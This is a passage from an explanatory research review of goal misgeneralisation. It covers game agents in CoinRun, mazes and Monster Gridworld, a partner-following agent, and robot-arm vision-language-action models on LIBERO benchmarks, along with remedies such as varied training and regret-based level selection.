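"Going to the coin" no longer described the agent's behaviour, but "going right" and "going to the wall" both did. To find out which fit better, the researchers made the wall passable. The agent went through it and continued right all 114 times that it got there. But the critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. The critic had therefore learned to value the wall in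 place of the coin, even though the agent's movements followed the rule of going right.

The coin may still have had a slight influence. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would run into it by accident, and their agent hit it somewhat more often. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and a network with memory. Their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

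Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, with the cheese always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. In another maze, the target during training was a yellow diagonal line in a random place. In the test, the agent could choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line was in the way. Nothing in training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so choosing the gem was a mistake only if the designer wanted the agent to find lines.

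The third kind of maze contained keys and chests. Opening a chest used up a key, and only opening chests earned reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before it opened the last chest, which delayed its reward.

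The top right corner of the screen showed the keys that the agent was carrying. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach them, though Langosco and colleagues don't give a rate for this. The agent apparently responded to anything that looked like a key, without distinguishing the-key-I-could-pick-up from the-key-I-am-carrying. Keys had been scarce in training, so it had probably rarely carried several at once.

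An agent can also cause the change itself. In Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld, the agent gained a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it without a shield. A monster that ran into a shielded agent disappeared along with the shield. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters but then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, so it collected fewer apples than it could have.

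Goal misgeneralisation can occur without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples in which the model asked for the values of two unknowns before evaluating an expression. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has none, it replied "What's 6?", asking a question first as in every example.

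### Following a partner that leads the wrong way

The clearest case of a role with a new occupant comes from an agent that learned to follow a partner. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) trained the agent in a simulated landscape, where it had to visit coloured spheres in a repeating order that changed from one episode to the next. With five spheres, a guess at the whole order has a one in twelve chance of being right.

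A scripted partner that knew the order was present part of the time. Following the partner earned no reward in itself, but the agent soon learned that it led to reward. The agent also learned to remember the route and continue alone after the partner had gone. It did the same with a recording of a human player. In 1,000 trials, every cycle the agent completed went in the direction the partner had shown.

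Shah and colleagues then paired the agent with a partner that always went to a wrong sphere. A player earns +1 for the first sphere and for each further sphere in the correct order, forwards or backwards. The order repeats, for example red, blue, green, yellow, purple, and then red again. A wrong sphere earns −1, and the player continues as if that sphere had been the first.

| Visit | Expert partner | Reward | Misleading partner | Reward |
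|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | +1 | Red | +1 |
| 2 | Blue | +1 | Green | −1 |
| 3 | Green | +1 | Purple | −1 |
| 4 | Yellow | +1 | Blue | −1 |
| 5 | Purple | +1 | Yellow | −1 |
| Total | | +5 | | −3 |

Each further lap adds 5 points with the expert and takes away 5 with the misleading partner. An agent that stood still would score 0.

The agent could have noticed the problem at the second visit, because its input included the rewards it had just received. The −1 at green means that green is not next to red in the cycle, so green's two neighbours are among blue, yellow and purple. An agent that stopped following its partner and guessed one of these three would be right two times in three. The misleading partner goes on to purple, the one wrong choice, and the agent follows it. Over 100 test runs with such a partner, the agent did far worse than a random policy.

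When Shah and colleagues instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This was a failure of capability, and the agent lost much less reward than it had with the misleading partner. It did so badly with that partner because it was still good at following.

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), an earlier account of the same agent, reports that the agent kept following a partner that led it correctly at first but switched to a wrong route halfway through. If a partner showed only a wrong route and then left, the agent repeated that route by itself.

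This is passive transfer with a bad result. The agent followed whoever filled the role of the-one-I-follow, and in training everyone in that role had known the order. It could therefore follow a human player it had never met, with no further training, but it could also follow a misleading partner. Bhoopchand and colleagues found a single number in the agent's memory that tracked whether a partner was present. The partners in training had been nearly perfect, so the agent had only needed to track whether one was there.

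One agent that had learned to follow a partner was trained further in a small, empty landscape with four spheres. It learned to work out the order of the spheres by experiment, with or without a partner. Such an agent can experiment when a partner misleads it, though it would still have to learn when to stop trusting the partner.

### Role, place, appearance and individual

An agent may go to a thing because of its role, its place or its appearance, or because it is one particular individual. In the setting where the agent was trained, the same thing often meets all four criteria. Suppose a household robot has learned to fetch its owner's mug. The owner has always drunk from the same blue mug, which has always stood by the sink.

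To find out how the robot identifies what to fetch, the owner starts drinking from a white mug and puts a glass by the sink. The owner then moves the old blue mug to a shelf and puts a new, identical-looking one on the table. A robot that goes by role will fetch the white mug, one that goes by place will fetch the glass, and one that goes by appearance may fetch either blue mug. Only a robot that has kept track of the old mug itself will reliably fetch it from the shelf. A single trip to the shelf would not show that the robot had done this, because a robot that goes by appearance would sometimes go there too.

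The cheese-seeking agent identified its target by place, and the agent that chose the yellow gem identified its target by appearance. The partner-following agent identified its partner by role, but that role could have been either the-one-moving-with-me or the-one-who-knows-the-order, because expert partners filled both. None of these experiments tested whether an agent tracked a particular individual, which would have required lookalikes.

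Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest a test of whether their agent, when it continues alone, remembers where its partner went or the order of the spheres. The test is to move the spheres just as the partner leaves, without changing the correct order. For example, suppose the red and green spheres in the table swap places after a full lap. An agent that remembers the order will still earn 5 points a lap. An agent that retraces the old path will now visit green, blue, red, yellow and purple, for rewards of −1, +1, +1, −1 and +1, or 1 point a lap. Both agents would earn the same before the spheres move.

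### Robot arms that reach for the old place

Researchers often compare vision-language-action models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that the standard test repeats the training tasks, with shifts in the objects' positions that are almost too small to see. They made larger changes and tested the vision-language-action models OpenVLA, π0 and the newer π0.5.

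OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 had all scored above 90 per cent on the standard test. When the objects changed position, OpenVLA and π0 almost always failed, while π0.5 still succeeded 38 per cent of the time on one group of tasks. Zhou and colleagues report that when the bottle had been moved, the arm went to its old location. When the bottle was missing, the gripper closed on air. When a can of soup replaced the bottle, the arm picked up the can, and it made almost the same movement when the instruction was a string of random letters.

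In a further test, the researchers moved the target progressively farther from its usual place. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded beyond 0.2 units, and π0.5 failed beyond about 0.4. *RageVLA* (2026) notes that the benchmark has two position tests. One swaps objects in all 40 tasks and the other gradually shifts the target in only ten, so their scores are not comparable.

A low score alone does not show goal misgeneralisation, because an arm could also fail by fumbling, so it matters where the arm goes. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) swapped the requested object with another and recorded where the arm went for six models on five tasks. Five models closed the gripper almost exclusively at the requested object's old position, where the other object now was. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the right object in 42 of 200 trials.

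The swap shows that these arms relied on location, but not whether the scene as a whole or the name in the instruction determined which location. Suppose a model has learned to pick up soup at the left of the table in one scene and milk at the back in another. It then sees the soup scene, with the milk on the right, and is told to pick up the milk. If the scene determines the movement, the arm will go left. If the word "milk" retrieves a stored location, it will go to the back. It will go right only if the model is locating the milk. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* uses a test of this kind and attributes the failures to an "instruction shortcut", in which the instruction retrieves the location.

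Other robot arms rely on the scene. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) describes a policy that had learned to put a named fruit on a plate. When the instruction named a different fruit, the arm still reached for the original one in all ten trials. When the fruit changed places but the instruction didn't, the arm grasped the right one in only three of 18 trials and otherwise went to the old location. The first result alone could reflect a preference for a certain fruit, but the second makes this unlikely.

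*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) separates changes that leave the memorised movement correct from those that require a new one. A table in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) shows how much this distinction matters by comparing π0.5 with a reasoning model that controls a robot arm, both trained on LIBERO.

| Change | Does the old movement still work? | π0.5 | Reasoning model |
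|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction reworded | Yes | 95.8% | 73.3% |
| Object looks different | Yes | 96.0% | 60.2% |
| Objects swapped | No | 20.8% | 57.5% |
| Different target named | No | 0.75% | 57.4% |

π0.5 does well on the first two changes partly because a policy that repeats a memorised movement does not need to understand the new wording or recognise the object in its new colour. Testing only those changes would make π0.5 look like the more robust of the two.

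π0.5 can use instructions when its task requires them. In *InstructMove* (2026), a benchmark designed to make the text indispensable, it could find a newly named object. But when the instruction named something that was not there, it reached for some other object 99 per cent of the time and lifted one 66 per cent of the time. Chapman's Sonja at least had a reply for this situation, "WHAT amulet?"

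### Whether the viewpoint was to blame

A world-centred view might seem to explain why an agent goes to a fixed place. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. It included the same model with and without a camera on the arm's wrist, which allows a partial check of this explanation. The table gives success rates for some of the models.

| Model | No change | Outside camera moved | Arm starts in a new pose | Objects added or moved |
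|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, outside and wrist cameras | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 77.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, outside camera only | 95.3% | 16.8% | 43.7% | 72.3% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 70.4% |
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 31.6% |

The wrist camera helped a great deal when the outside camera moved, but that test did not change the wrist camera's own view. When the objects changed, success fell by 20 points with the wrist camera and 23 without it. The agent-centred view therefore did little to stop the model from relying on familiar positions. When the arm started in a new pose, the version with the wrist camera did worse than the version without it.

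The last column looks milder than the results of Zhou and colleagues because it combines two tests. For five of the ten models, including π0, adding objects to the table made little difference, but moving the target lowered success considerably. Fei and colleagues also kept the relations that identified the target, so a bowl next to a cookie box stayed next to it.

Viewpoint does not explain the video game results either. CoinRun's picture scrolls with the player's figure, and the partner-following agent sensed its surroundings with simulated laser beams spreading from its body. The agent in Monster Gridworld saw the whole map, yet all three misgeneralised. In CoinRun and Monster Gridworld, the problem went away when researchers varied the training without changing the view.

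An agent-centred view can make a new situation look like a familiar one, as it did when Ye and colleagues rotated the image to match the figure's heading. But if two things have always occurred together, such as the coin and the end of the level, the agent cannot tell from any viewpoint which one earned the reward.

Many robot-arm failures are unrelated to goals. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models under 22 disturbances, such as blurred images and delayed commands, none of which changed the target's starting position. Success rates fell from 79–97 per cent to 40–63 per cent. On average, the models kept a third of their usual success rate when something blocked part of the view, but 78 per cent when an extra object was on the table.

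These tests also suggest that the models do not completely ignore language. An instruction can disrupt a movement even if the model barely needs it to choose one. Fei and colleagues had found that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as usual on one group of tasks with no instruction. But when Chen and colleagues added distracting text to the instruction, the same model's success rate fell to less than 1 per cent of its usual level.

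### Varying what had always stayed the same

The most direct remedy is to include training cases that separate the intended goal from its substitutes, and very few can be enough. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of the level, and their agent learned to find coins anywhere. In Monster Gridworld, training on episodes of 100 steps worked because the agent then experienced a world without monsters.

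The problem was harder to fix in the maze. Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, but the agent still relied on location until that region was quite large. It is hard to predict how much variation a task needs.

Random variation also may not include enough of the cases that matter. In a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that pursues keys for their own sake does almost as well as one whose only goal is to open chests. Their performance differs more in a maze with 10 keys and 3 chests. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compared random variation with a method that selects levels by *regret*, the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible. Levels where a wrong goal lowers the agent's reward have high regret, so the agent trains on them more. Agents trained this way were more robust than those trained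 on random levels, which could still misgeneralise.

*CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, let the agent keep learning on levels with the coin elsewhere, without telling it what earned reward there. The agent then went for the coin. This method requires examples of the new setting, which designers don't have if they didn't foresee the change.

Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 varied robot-arm demonstrations and trained OpenVLA-OFT further on them. Overall success on their benchmark rose from 67.9 to 79.5 per cent. Success rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent with the outside camera moved, but only from 68.7 to 77.6 per cent with changed objects and from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent with a new starting pose. By October 2026, *ΔWAM* (2026) had reached 87.8 per cent overall, 2.1 points ahead of π0.5, though its method alone did not solve the problem of new viewpoints or large rearrangements.

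More variety in training can also do harm. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) describes an experiment that increased the number of camera viewpoints in training from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoints. Success in unfamiliar combinations of task and viewpoint dropped to zero, because the viewpoint now indicated which task the robot was doing and gave the policy a new shortcut. To avoid such shortcuts, the factors that vary in training have to vary independently of one another.

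*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* recommends training the arms that retrieve a location from the instruction on demonstrations in which the same instruction requires different movements in different scenes. Bhoopchand and colleagues similarly propose training their agent with some partners that are unreliable and some that have other goals, so that it can learn whom to follow. Shah and colleagues agree with this approach but doubt that anyone can anticipate every relevant change. Their example is an assistant that arranged a user's social life before the pandemic, when "book a restaurant" and "arrange what the user wants" nearly always called for the same action.

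Other researchers have changed the design of the robot's controller. *PREM* (2026) added a memory to π0.5, which raised the success rate when positions changed from 25.7 to 43.1 per cent. Most of the gain came from one group of tasks, where success rose from 16.2 to 67.4 per cent. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reached 45 per cent success across swapped objects and changed targets, compared with 11 per cent for π0.5. However, it did no better than π0.5 on swaps in one of the four groups.

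*AgenticRoboRL* (2026) used a trained planner to direct an arm policy, much like the smart planner and dumb executive that Agre and Chapman had criticised. With the planner, success on swapped objects and changed targets rose from 50 to 71 per cent. *HarnessPAI* (2026), which adds a layer of software around the robot's policy, reports 493 successes in 500 trials with swapped objects. In other tests on the same group of tasks, π0.5 alone had succeeded less than a fifth of the time.
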